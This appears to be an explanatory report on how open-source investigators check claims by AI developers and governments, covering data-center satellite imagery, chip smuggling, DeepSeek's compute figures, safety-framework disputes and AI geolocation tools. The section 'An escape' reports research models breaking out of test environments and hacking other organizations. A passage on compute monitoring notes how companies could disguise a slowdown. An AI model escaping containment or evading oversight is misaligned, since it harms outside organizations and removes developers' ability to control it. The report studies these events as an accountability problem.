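# AI-Assisted Open-Source Investigation as a Check on AI Developers and Governments

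## What open-source investigation is and how it came to AI

Open-source investigation is research that relies on information anyone may lawfully obtain, free or for a fee, such as satellite photographs, building permits, customs records, company registers, government tenders and social media posts. The term is unrelated to open-source software, which is program code that anyone may inspect and modify. Human rights groups, journalists and arms-control analysts have long used these sources to check what governments and companies say about themselves. In the mid-2020s, some of them began investigating the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the huge data centers that house the computers, and the governments that want such computers for themselves.

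### What counts as open

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, defines information as open if any member of the public can observe, purchase or request it without special legal status or unauthorized access. Observing includes viewing a website that requires a login, if anyone may register. Purchasing includes buying a commercial satellite image or access to a trade database, but not using a service that sells only to police or licensed private investigators. Requesting means using a freedom-of-information law, under which a state agency owes everyone the same answer. Asking a company for a document as a favor does not count.

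Espionage falls outside the definition because a spy depends on secret or unauthorized access. An investigator can cross this boundary by accident, since a restricted file may be one click away from a public one. That is why the group PITG puts "We don't hack" first among the rules it proposes in *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026). (OSINT, or open-source intelligence, strictly means the use of open information to guide military or political decisions, though many people use the term for all open-source investigation.) Official inspection falls outside the definition too, since an inspector enters a site by legal right. So does whistleblowing, in which an insider chooses to reveal something, because the Berkeley definition classes whatever an investigator learns by communicating with a source as closed-source information. An ordinary press interview is therefore closed-source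 as well, and newspaper investigations often mix open and closed sources.

Leaks are hard to classify. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley accept that stolen files are technically open once someone has posted them on the public web, where anyone can read them, but warn that law or ethics may still rule out some uses. Koenig, a lawyer who helped coordinate the Berkeley project, had earlier used a definition that excluded anything obtained illegally or through legal process such as a subpoena.

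The term "open-source" describes access to information and has little to do with whether the information is true. A press release is open-source information, and so is a forged photograph on a public website. Openness does let other people repeat an investigator's work. A skeptic can order the same satellite image or read the same permit, whereas the reader of a leak has to trust whoever passed it on. Because open sources can be false, investigators look for corroboration, meaning support for a finding from a second source that does not depend on the first.

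The systematic use of open sources expanded in the early to mid-twentieth century, when analysts combed foreign radio broadcasts and newspapers for intelligence. The web and then the smartphone greatly increased the amount of material available. Human rights investigators came to rely on it because a state may refuse them entry or admit them only long after the events, and they rarely have police powers. Someone who wants to check an AI company from outside faces much the same obstacles.

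### The nuclear precedent

Arms-control analysts faced this problem decades earlier, with industrial sites whose owners had strong reasons to keep visitors out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in the United Nations system, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors visit sites that states have declared, measure the material there, and install seals and cameras. As of June 2025, 191 states had agreements in force providing for these checks.

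The IAEA uses open sources even though it has its own inspectors. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), it lists commercial satellite imagery and trade data among its sources, alongside measurements and samples from the field, and reports progress in using machine learning to collect and process information. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sorts the agency's evidence into what states declare, what its inspections and other field activities find, and everything else, including open sources. Krawec says the method works because analysts compare each kind of evidence with the others. For open sources, they have a database that searches the web by keyword and adds new news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. An AI system ranks each item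 by likely relevance, and a human analyst confirms or discards it.

Outsiders do similar work without any right of entry. The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research body in Washington, publishes its own assessments of the agency's findings, as in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). *ONN Expands Research Reach and Uptake at INMM 67th Annual Meeting* describes Open Nuclear Network's multi-year project with VERTIC on North Korea's nuclear program, and a separate presentation on what commercial images can and cannot show at nuclear test sites. Such checking by people outside governments and international institutions is sometimes called "societal verification", and the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Too much information, too little IAEA* presents it as a complement to the agency's work.

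Images can only partly replace inspectors, as the IAEA's work in Iran shows. The agency withdrew its inspectors after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and then followed most of those sites through commercial images. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the images were good enough to establish severe damage at a heavy water plant in March 2026. In February they had also shown regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade. The images could not show what the vehicles carried, so the agency asked Iran to let inspectors in to verify the inventory. Iran repeated its position that the attacks had made normal inspections untenable.

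The agency estimates that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of its most highly enriched uranium on June 13, 2025, the day the attacks began. By June 2026 the agency could not provide any information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, and it did not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant was. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had still not returned in November to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The agency could follow buildings and traffic through satellite images, but it could no longer account for the uranium.

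AI has no international inspectorate, so outsiders must rely on what companies choose to disclose and what open sources contain. A trained AI model is also harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and sample, because the model is a file that its owner can copy. Krawec nonetheless rates an open-source database for AI, modeled on the IAEA's, as one of the most practical tools to borrow, because independent researchers could build it without the consent of any state or developer. The database would capture only some of the relevant sites, chips or contracts.

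### Why AI leaves traces

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Training means running a model over huge quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its output. This takes so many simple calculations that developers need AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips.

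"Compute" can mean either the capacity of a set of AI chips or the number of operations a developer uses to train a particular model. Capacity limits the operations available for training, but a company with many chips may instead use them to serve customers, run experiments, or train several models at once. Capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given set of chips in peak performance. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI estimated that roughly 15 million H100-equivalents had been delivered worldwide over the previous several years. It estimated that the leading sites of mid-2024 held about 100,000 each, and forecast that a single site, xAI's Colossus 2, would hold 1.4 million in 2026.

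That many chips need a data center, a building or campus that powers and cools them. A site that draws one gigawatt uses about as much power as a million American homes. Some of that power goes to cooling and other overhead, so analysts distinguish a facility's total power from its IT power, the most its computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI estimates that total power is typically about 1.3 times IT power. Each gigawatt of IT power costs about $44 billion to build, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

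Nobody can hide a project of that size from a satellite, though much of what happens inside stays out of view. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit founded by Manhattan Project veterans in 1945, had already published a guide to reading satellite images of a Chinese nuclear reactor. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applies the same methods to AI data centers. An analyst looks for long, pale, flat-roofed halls surrounded by electrical substations, gas turbines with round exhaust stacks, rows of backup generators, and cooling units topped with fans. Images in which each pixel covers 50 centimeters are sharp enough to show most of these features. Commercial providers charge from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and older or coarser images are free.

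The chips are indoors, so investigators rely on proxies, visible features that help them estimate what they can't see. For instance, they can use cooling equipment to make a rough estimate of chip capacity. Proxies can also produce false positives, cases that a method flags wrongly. FAS warns that a large pale building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

Building a data center also creates records. Builders apply for permits, turbines need environmental approval, and a utility may announce how much power it has agreed to supply. Even a complete set of images and permits may not show who is using the machines. AI companies often rent capacity from cloud providers such as Amazon or Oracle, and the terms for a given building are sometimes secret, as 404 Media notes in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

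The chips also leave a commercial trail, because they are bought and shipped across borders. Customs databases list shipments, company registers name directors and owners, and public institutions publish tenders. One type of tender is the request for proposal (RFP), in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites bids. An RFP does not show that the buyer bought anything.

Since October 2022, the US Department of Commerce has enforced export controls, legal limits on selling certain goods abroad, that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. According to Fortune (2026), the aim is to keep adversaries from getting technology that can power autonomous weapons and military supercomputers. The rules change over time and differ by country, so an investigator has to establish a shipment's date and destination before calling it a breach. In November 2025, for example, the department decided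 to allow sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. Investigators usually suspect diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The width of that range shows how much of the trade escapes notice.

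### Who investigates

One of the first large cases came from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records. For a New York Times article of August 2024, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated bodies buying restricted Nvidia chips. In trade records from the same investigation, a Vietnamese company appeared to import servers with such chips from Taiwan and send similar hardware to Beijing. C4ADS (2026) published a report in September that combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to map such routes. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also study Chinese military procurement, among other subjects.

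Data centers drew attention a little later. In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building, or the power they consume. Epoch AI used such images anyway, combining them with permits and company statements. Its free public database opened in November 2025 with 13 large American sites, which together held about 15% of the chip capacity delivered worldwide.

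SynMax is a commercial firm that sells analysis of satellite images. Its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) addresses investors, suppliers and builders. Newspaper teams, which belong to commercial publishers, use such firms' data and also do their own research. The Financial Times drew on SynMax in April 2026 for a report that almost 40% of US data center projects risked falling behind schedule, which the companies denied. According to Tom's Hardware, the New York Times reviewed about 3,800 Chinese procurement records for a later investigation of the military's interest in Nvidia chips.

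These organizations have their own motives. SynMax wants to sell its product to people who doubt official timetables. In its 2024 announcement, C4ADS said it wanted "to undermine China's access" to products used for mass surveillance. Neither motive makes a finding wrong, and anyone can check the findings against the images and documents if the investigator has published them or said where to find them.

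Overlap between the organizations is harder for a reader to notice. The researcher behind the FAS study had worked on Epoch AI's database, and the study's account of xAI's Colossus in Memphis uses images annotated for that project, so the two are not fully independent sources where they agree about Colossus. News coverage can also make one source look like several. After the Financial Times published SynMax's figures, Tom's Hardware, in *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, and PYMNTS, in *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*, repeated them.

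There is plenty of material, and there are people with the skill to read it. Which claims by AI companies and states can they test, and how well? Does anyone behave differently after they publish their findings?

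## Which claims can be checked from outside

Outsiders can test a claim only if what it describes would leave evidence they can get. Data centers and chip purchases leave such evidence, but the records of a training run are on the developer's own machines. Companies and governments often make both kinds of claim in a single announcement, so an investigator has to separate the claims before testing them.

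### What kind of trace

A claim is physical if it concerns something a camera could record, such as whether a site exists, its roof is on or its cooling fans are turning. Investigators can settle many of these claims with satellite images.

A claim is commercial if it concerns a transaction, such as the purchase, shipment or lease of AI chips. Other parties hold much of the evidence, so the company making the claim would find it hard to fake. But transactions show who paid for chips better than they show who uses them. Anthropic, for example, rents some of its capacity from Google, so under the method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Google DeepMind's total excludes whatever Google rents to others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes its estimates of how much capacity each frontier developer uses as more tentative than the institute's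 usual data work.

A claim is documentary if published texts are enough to test it. For example, a company may promise to release a safety report with each new model, or to appoint a director by a certain date. Anyone can later check whether the company published the report or announced the appointment.

The remaining claims are internal. They concern how a developer trained a model, what its tests found, or whether a model stayed inside its test environment. The direct evidence is in logs that the developer controls. Anyone with an account can test how a released model behaves, but customers can't test pre-release versions or see the results of the developer's own tests.

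Some claims about a model's inner workings are difficult even for the developer to prove. Techniques for reading those workings are not yet good enough to verify such claims reliably to anyone else, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. The board is more hopeful about verifying how much compute a developer uses, where its chips are, and whether it followed its declared safety procedures. It proposes audits, records that are hard to falsify, special features in the chips, and legal protection for whistleblowers. All of these methods need cooperation from the developer or someone who works there, so a journalist working from satellite images may still be unable to check a claim that the board considers verifiable.

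Suppose a company announces that it has trained a new model safely on 100,000 chips at its site in Texas. A photograph can confirm that the site exists, and sales records may provide weaker support for the number of chips. Neither shows whether the company trained the model there, let alone safely. A reader who sees the site confirmed may mistakenly trust the rest of the announcement just as much.

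### False, plausible, true

Outsiders usually find it easier to refute a claim than to prove it. A dated photograph of an empty field refutes the claim that a data center is running there. A photograph of a finished building with its fans turning is much weaker evidence that the building is full of working chips, since a half-empty hall also needs cooling.

Many claims end up somewhere in between. They are plausible, in the sense that they have passed a test they could have failed. How much this is worth depends on how easily a false claim would have passed the same test. In the language of probability, evidence strengthens a claim by the ratio

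P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false).

Investigators can judge a test of a company's claim by the ratio of the probability that a true account would pass to the probability that a false one would. If the ratio is 1, passing the test is no evidence that the account is true. The ratio is high when a chip seller, a customs office and a power utility each hold records that fit a company's account of a purchase, because a false account would be unlikely to match them all. If the only test is whether the company's own figures add up, the ratio is close to 1, because a careful liar will pass about as often as an honest engineer.

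Outsiders can realistically prove that a particular thing exists or that something happened in public, but they can rarely prove a sweeping negative. If a company claims that "none of our models has ever left its test environment," an outsider could disprove it with one counterexample, but to prove it they would have to check every test the company ever ran.

### A training figure: DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model, DeepSeek-V3, with an unusually detailed account of its training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

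DeepSeek's training process is internal, but the company published enough numbers for outsiders to check whether they are consistent. Outsiders can compare how many operations the training needed with how many the chips could have performed.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it activates only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek reports using 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage. An H800 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for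 training. So:

- Operations needed: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴
- Operations available: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴
- Utilization, the share of the available operations that the training used: 3.3 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 35%

Chips in a large training run do not get close to 100% utilization, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Developers have commonly reported between about 30% and 50%, so 35% is unremarkable. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a coarser 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak speed is about twice as high. Against that peak, utilization would be about 17%, which is low but not suspicious for a method that few had tried at this scale.

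This arithmetic could have shown the claim to be false. Even at 100% of the 8-bit peak, a model of this size would have needed about 460,000 chip-hours to process that many tokens. If DeepSeek had claimed 300,000, outsiders would have known that at least one of its numbers was wrong. The test is much weaker against a false claim above that minimum. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many hours as it reported, its true utilization would have been about 17% of the 16-bit peak, and outsiders could not have detected this from the published figures.

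Outsiders can check only one of the three inputs themselves. DeepSeek published the model's parameters, so anyone can download and count them. The numbers of tokens and chip-hours come only from the company, though they are consistent with other figures in its report. DeepSeek gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for 14.8 trillion tokens. Its 2,048 chips would have needed 54 days to supply that many hours, which fits its statement that pretraining took less than two months. This consistency doesn't corroborate the figures, because they all come from DeepSeek and anyone inventing them would have made sure they agreed.

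DeepSeek's claim is therefore plausible but unproved. It is also narrower than it sounds, because the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and test runs and is based on an assumed rental price rather than an actual bill. These details are easy to get wrong. In one test case from *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a project on automated evaluation of research reports, an AI fact-checker correctly rejected a sentence that put the chip time at "2,788M" hours, which is a thousand times too high. But it also wrongly described the cost as an outside estimate that did not appear in DeepSeek's paper, which gives the figure in its introduction.

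### A correction that outsiders cannot check

The makers of the leading American models publish much less. Outsiders have no official count of parameters, tokens or chip-hours for Anthropic's Claude models, so they estimate training compute from things like the price Anthropic charges. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that these estimates had typically been too high. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

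In an earlier correction of this kind, Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not count as a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick added a note about this to an article, and Willison (2025) quotes the note.

One outside estimator's revision, made within a day, shows how much room there is for error. In a LessWrong discussion that began with a post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess that Anthropic had initially trained its Opus 4 series of models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. As with DeepSeek, training takes about 6 × N × rN operations, or 6rN², where N is the number of active parameters and r is the number of training tokens per parameter. Nesov had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations. The new assumptions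 of 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter give 0.7 × 10²⁶.

Fairly modest changes to two guesses thus cut the estimate by a factor of four, partly because the formula squares the model's size. To keep the estimate in line with what Anthropic seems to earn on each query, Nesov also had to assume that the company's chips run less efficiently than he had thought. He revised the estimate because of a statement from the company, and prices alone could not have shown which set of assumptions was right.

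Nobody outside Anthropic can check that statement either. Kaplan gave a ceiling for most of the models Anthropic released during the year, but not the sizes or token counts a reader would need to repeat the DeepSeek calculation. Because the ceiling doesn't cover every model, the largest ones may well have used more, as Nesov pointed out. An outsider who had published a high estimate for one model could not tell from Kaplan's statement whether that estimate was wrong.

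There is still reason to believe Kaplan, because Anthropic and many of its employees know the true numbers, and any of those employees could expose a false statement. But the company has a stake in arguments about regulation in which these numbers matter. California's AI safety law, SB 53, is aimed at developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so whether the law applies to a company can depend on a quantity that only the company can measure. A few days before Kaplan's post, the former White House adviser David Sacks criticized a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about 100 times below the level of leading models, which puts that level at roughly 10²⁷. If Kaplan is right, most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than a tenth of that.

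The correction also matters for outside investigation. backslashN called it bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since a developer that needs fewer operations can use fewer chips, and a smaller cluster is easier to miss. Nesov was less worried and replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need.

### A safety promise

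Outsiders can check a company's promise more easily when it is in writing. In published safety frameworks, frontier developers state which dangerous abilities they will test for and what safeguards they will apply if they find them. They usually release a new model with a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. A watchdog can read the framework as a list of conditions ("if a model reaches this level, we will do that"), find the level the model reached in the system card, and check whether the company had described the matching safeguard by the day of release.

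The framework may change in the meantime, so watchdogs need dated copies. A simple program can save a company's policy page at regular intervals, compare each copy with the previous one and flag any words added or removed. The comparison is reliable for the pages it covers and makes it hard for a company to drop a promise quietly. A person still has to decide whether an edit matters, because most are trivial, and the program will miss anything the company announces on a page it does not monitor.

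The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, used the method in February 2026, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to guard against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its true abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release, which would violate both the framework and SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that this reading of the framework was wrong, and that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for a long time without human help. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that it had tried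 to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with the model.

The two sides agreed on the model's risk level but disagreed about the meaning of a sentence. A careful reader can show that a company's conduct does not fit one natural reading of its promise, but only a regulator or a court can decide which reading binds the company. If OpenAI's reading is right, the outcome depends on how autonomous the model is, and OpenAI relied on internal tests to judge that. Automatic tracking could also have missed OpenAI's clarification. OpenAI put it in a safety report, so a program that monitored only the framework would have had no edit to flag.

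A second dispute left less room for interpretation. In September 2026 the Midas Project said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and had not done so for its latest releases. Forlini (2026) reported the complaint in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. It is normally hard to establish that something is missing, but here it is fairly easy because people know from the promise where to look, and OpenAI could refute the charge by pointing to the documents. Confirming that the documents are missing would not settle whether OpenAI broke the law.

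Outsiders can also show that a company kept its word. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that gave the nonprofit foundation controlling the company a year to appoint a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation named the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a highly critical review of OpenAI's conduct since the agreement, concedes that the appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline. It also objects that the two boards still consist almost entirely of the same people. That is open to debate, but it doesn't change the finding that OpenAI kept this promise.

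The promise was easy to check because it specified an act, a deadline and a public result. Safety frameworks contain few promises like that. A watchdog can confirm that a company published a test result, but it would need inside information to know whether the company ran the test competently or left out a worse result.

### A pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's parameters and the quality of its alignment (the work of making a model behave as intended), and that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

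Anthropic delayed one training run and went on with its other research. The chips it had set aside for the run could serve customers or run experiments in the meantime, and the buildings would look the same from above. The delay would not show up in sales records either, because a company that postpones a job still pays for the capacity it has leased. Outsiders might have noticed if Anthropic had switched off its chips for six weeks. Idle chips draw less power and give off less heat, so the cooling fans would have slowed down.

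Outsiders would also need to know the original schedule, but developers don't normally announce when they will start pretraining. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a run that begins in January is late or on time. Knowing when Anthropic releases the finished model will help little, because a summer release would be consistent with the delay, an ordinary schedule or a technical problem. Only something drastic would count strongly against Amodei's account, such as the appearance in January of a model much larger than any before it, because Anthropic could hardly have trained it in the time available.

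No satellite image or public record could confirm the statement that no incident lay behind the decision, because it rules out every possible incident and makes a claim about motive. A leak could refute it.

People have debated how much the delay matters without being able to establish that it took place. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A model from Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Both assessments rely on Anthropic's account of its own schedule.

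In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Lifland's colleagues Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to check a slowdown. Each company would keep a database of every job its chips perform, recording the chip-hours, type of chip, model and purpose. An independent auditor would verify the database, and the company would publish the share of its chip time that went to each purpose, such as serving customers or making models more capable. With these records, an auditor could see whether a large pretraining job was running in December. Dean and Larsen say the basic version of their scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong reason to disguise what they are doing. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

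The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses a cheaper instrument, a power meter that detects tampering and could measure how much energy chips use over time. The board notes that such meters can't reveal anything about the computation itself, so they could not distinguish pretraining from a week of heavy customer use.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its compute and describes a plan for evaluators from several outside organizations to monitor them. Amodei wrote in November that work with evaluators inside the company had begun. The evaluators might be able to confirm the delay by looking at the records, but until they do, the public has to rely on Anthropic's own account.

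### An escape

With the pause, the public at least had an announcement to examine. When something goes wrong inside a laboratory, outsiders may not know there is anything to look for. The computer security researcher Thorsten Holz wrote about this problem in *Science* in August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. *Who checks what AI can do?* gave the companies credit for reporting these events, but argued that outside the companies "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened".

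Each of the three tasks Holz names has a separate obstacle. To discover an escape, someone has to see it in the records of the test, which the developer keeps. To reproduce it, an outsider would need the same unreleased model and a copy of the environment it escaped from. To verify the company's account, an outsider would need the logs and some assurance that they were complete.

Holz's argument about discovery is a little too strong. When a model breaks into another organization's systems, it leaves traces in that organization's logs as well as the developer's. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A victim like that may well notice a break-in, but it is much less likely to be able to tell whether the intruder was an AI model acting without instructions or a person using one. If a model escaped without harming anyone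 outside, there would be no second set of logs.

The disclosures are still good evidence that the break-ins happened, because a company damages itself by admitting that its model broke into someone else's computers. They are much weaker evidence for what the company adds about the limits of the event, such as that the model reached nothing else or that the fault is now fixed, because these statements are in its interest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI followed its disclosure by asking the state to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI may have been sincerely concerned, or it may have been trying to shape rules that were coming anyway, and outsiders can't tell which from the incident itself.

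Nobody should rank developers by the number of incidents they have disclosed, because that number is a minimum and depends on how carefully each company looks and how willing it is to talk. A developer with no reported escapes may have had none, failed to notice them, or kept quiet. Penalizing the companies that report would also give the others a reason to stay silent.

Giving outsiders access to an AI developer helps, but the public does not get to see what they saw. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic in the fall of 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found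 most informative, explaining that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still disclose that the cuts had happened and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR about what is in them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even METR was unsure what to conclude from it.

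## What AI tools add to an investigation and how they err

When a claim leaves public evidence, investigators often have more of it than they can read. Reading the 100,000 Chinese procurement documents that C4ADS reviewed would take one analyst over 3,000 hours at two minutes each. AI tools can now find and translate documents, extract names and figures, work out where a photograph was taken, look for buildings in satellite images, and run long web searches with little supervision. They do most of this much faster than people. They also make mistakes that are easy to miss, because their wrong answers are just as fluent.

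### Locating photographs

A contractor who posts a photo of a half-built data hall may reveal where the data center is. Geolocation is the work of finding where a photo was taken. An investigator doing it by hand compares road markings, plants, signs and skylines in the photo with maps and street-level images, which can take days.

Bellingcat, an investigative group, ran 500 geolocation tests in June 2025, using 25 of its own holiday photos. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, and Google Lens, an image search tool, beat most of the language models. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes how Bellingcat repeated the tests two months later with 20 of the photos and 24 models, scoring each answer from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (the right neighborhood, trail or landmark). Google's AI Mode came first, and OpenAI's new GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high.

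One photo showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel by the beach in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Most of the older models had named the right country, but many chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. The more expensive versions of GPT-5 chose a beach in France. Only AI Mode named the town. Twenty photos are too few to rank 24 models with much confidence, but the Noordwijk mistake is a typical one, in which a model matches a striking feature to another place that has one.

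Researchers ran larger tests in 2026. In *GeoAgent* (2026), leading models did better than six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from Google Street View. That was a low bar, since the volunteers' average miss ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 kilometers. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, set a much higher one. They put 23 models into an offline copy of Street View, where a model could turn, zoom and move along the road, and included 42 locations from the finals of the game's world championship. The score for a guess that misses by d kilometers is approximately

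5,000 × exp(−10d ÷ 14,917).

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to a miss of 207 kilometers. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770, equivalent to 70 kilometers. But the finalists had one minute and a map to click on, whereas the models had up to 40 steps and had to give coordinates without a map. Taking the better of two guesses also raises the human average.

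A guess that is off by 207 kilometers may identify the region but not the building. The models did worse on tasks closer to an investigator's last step. The best of them named the street, city, state or country correctly in 62.5% of cases, but found, read or counted a nearby object correctly in only 35%. Mao and colleagues examined the failures of four models and found that poor navigation caused more of them than misreading the scene did.

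The ranking may also undervalue caution. Across all models, 46% of the championship attempts scored zero, mostly because the model gave no answer. GPT-5.2 declined so often that it ranked near the bottom. On a separate set of 80 locations, it averaged 4,324 points when it did answer, though those may have been the easier locations. Still, an investigator may lose a week if a model confidently names the wrong town, but loses little if it gives no answer.

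Investigators shouldn't put much weight on a model's stated reasons. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations of where a picture was taken with 800 explanations from three expert GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 91% of the time, against 90% to 97% for the experts. But when explanations were scored from 0 to 100 for agreement with an expert's, other experts averaged 57 and the best model 44. A language model that was told the location but never saw the picture scored 18, and some small models that did see it scored only a few points more. Experts notice different things, so a low score doesn't prove that a reason is false. But the researchers also found models citing details that were not in the picture, apparently to justify a guess they had already made.

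A model's answer about where a photo was taken is best used as a suggestion of where to look. The evidence comes from a person matching features in the photo, such as rooflines, roads and pylons, to a dated image of that spot.

### Finding documents

AI search tools let an investigator ask a question in ordinary language and get an answer with links, but the links did poorly in early tests. In early 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight such tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address of each. The researchers chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of a Google search. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified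 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times. The test was limited, since the researchers ran each query only once and few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation that Google would find.

In a broader test in October, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). Sourcing was seriously deficient in 31%, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions.

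These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories that the BBC had published the same day in six languages. Four of the chatbots got more than 90% right, and the best got 95.6%. The multiple-choice format helped them, since accuracy fell by 16% to 17% on average when the researchers removed the answer options from a later set of questions.

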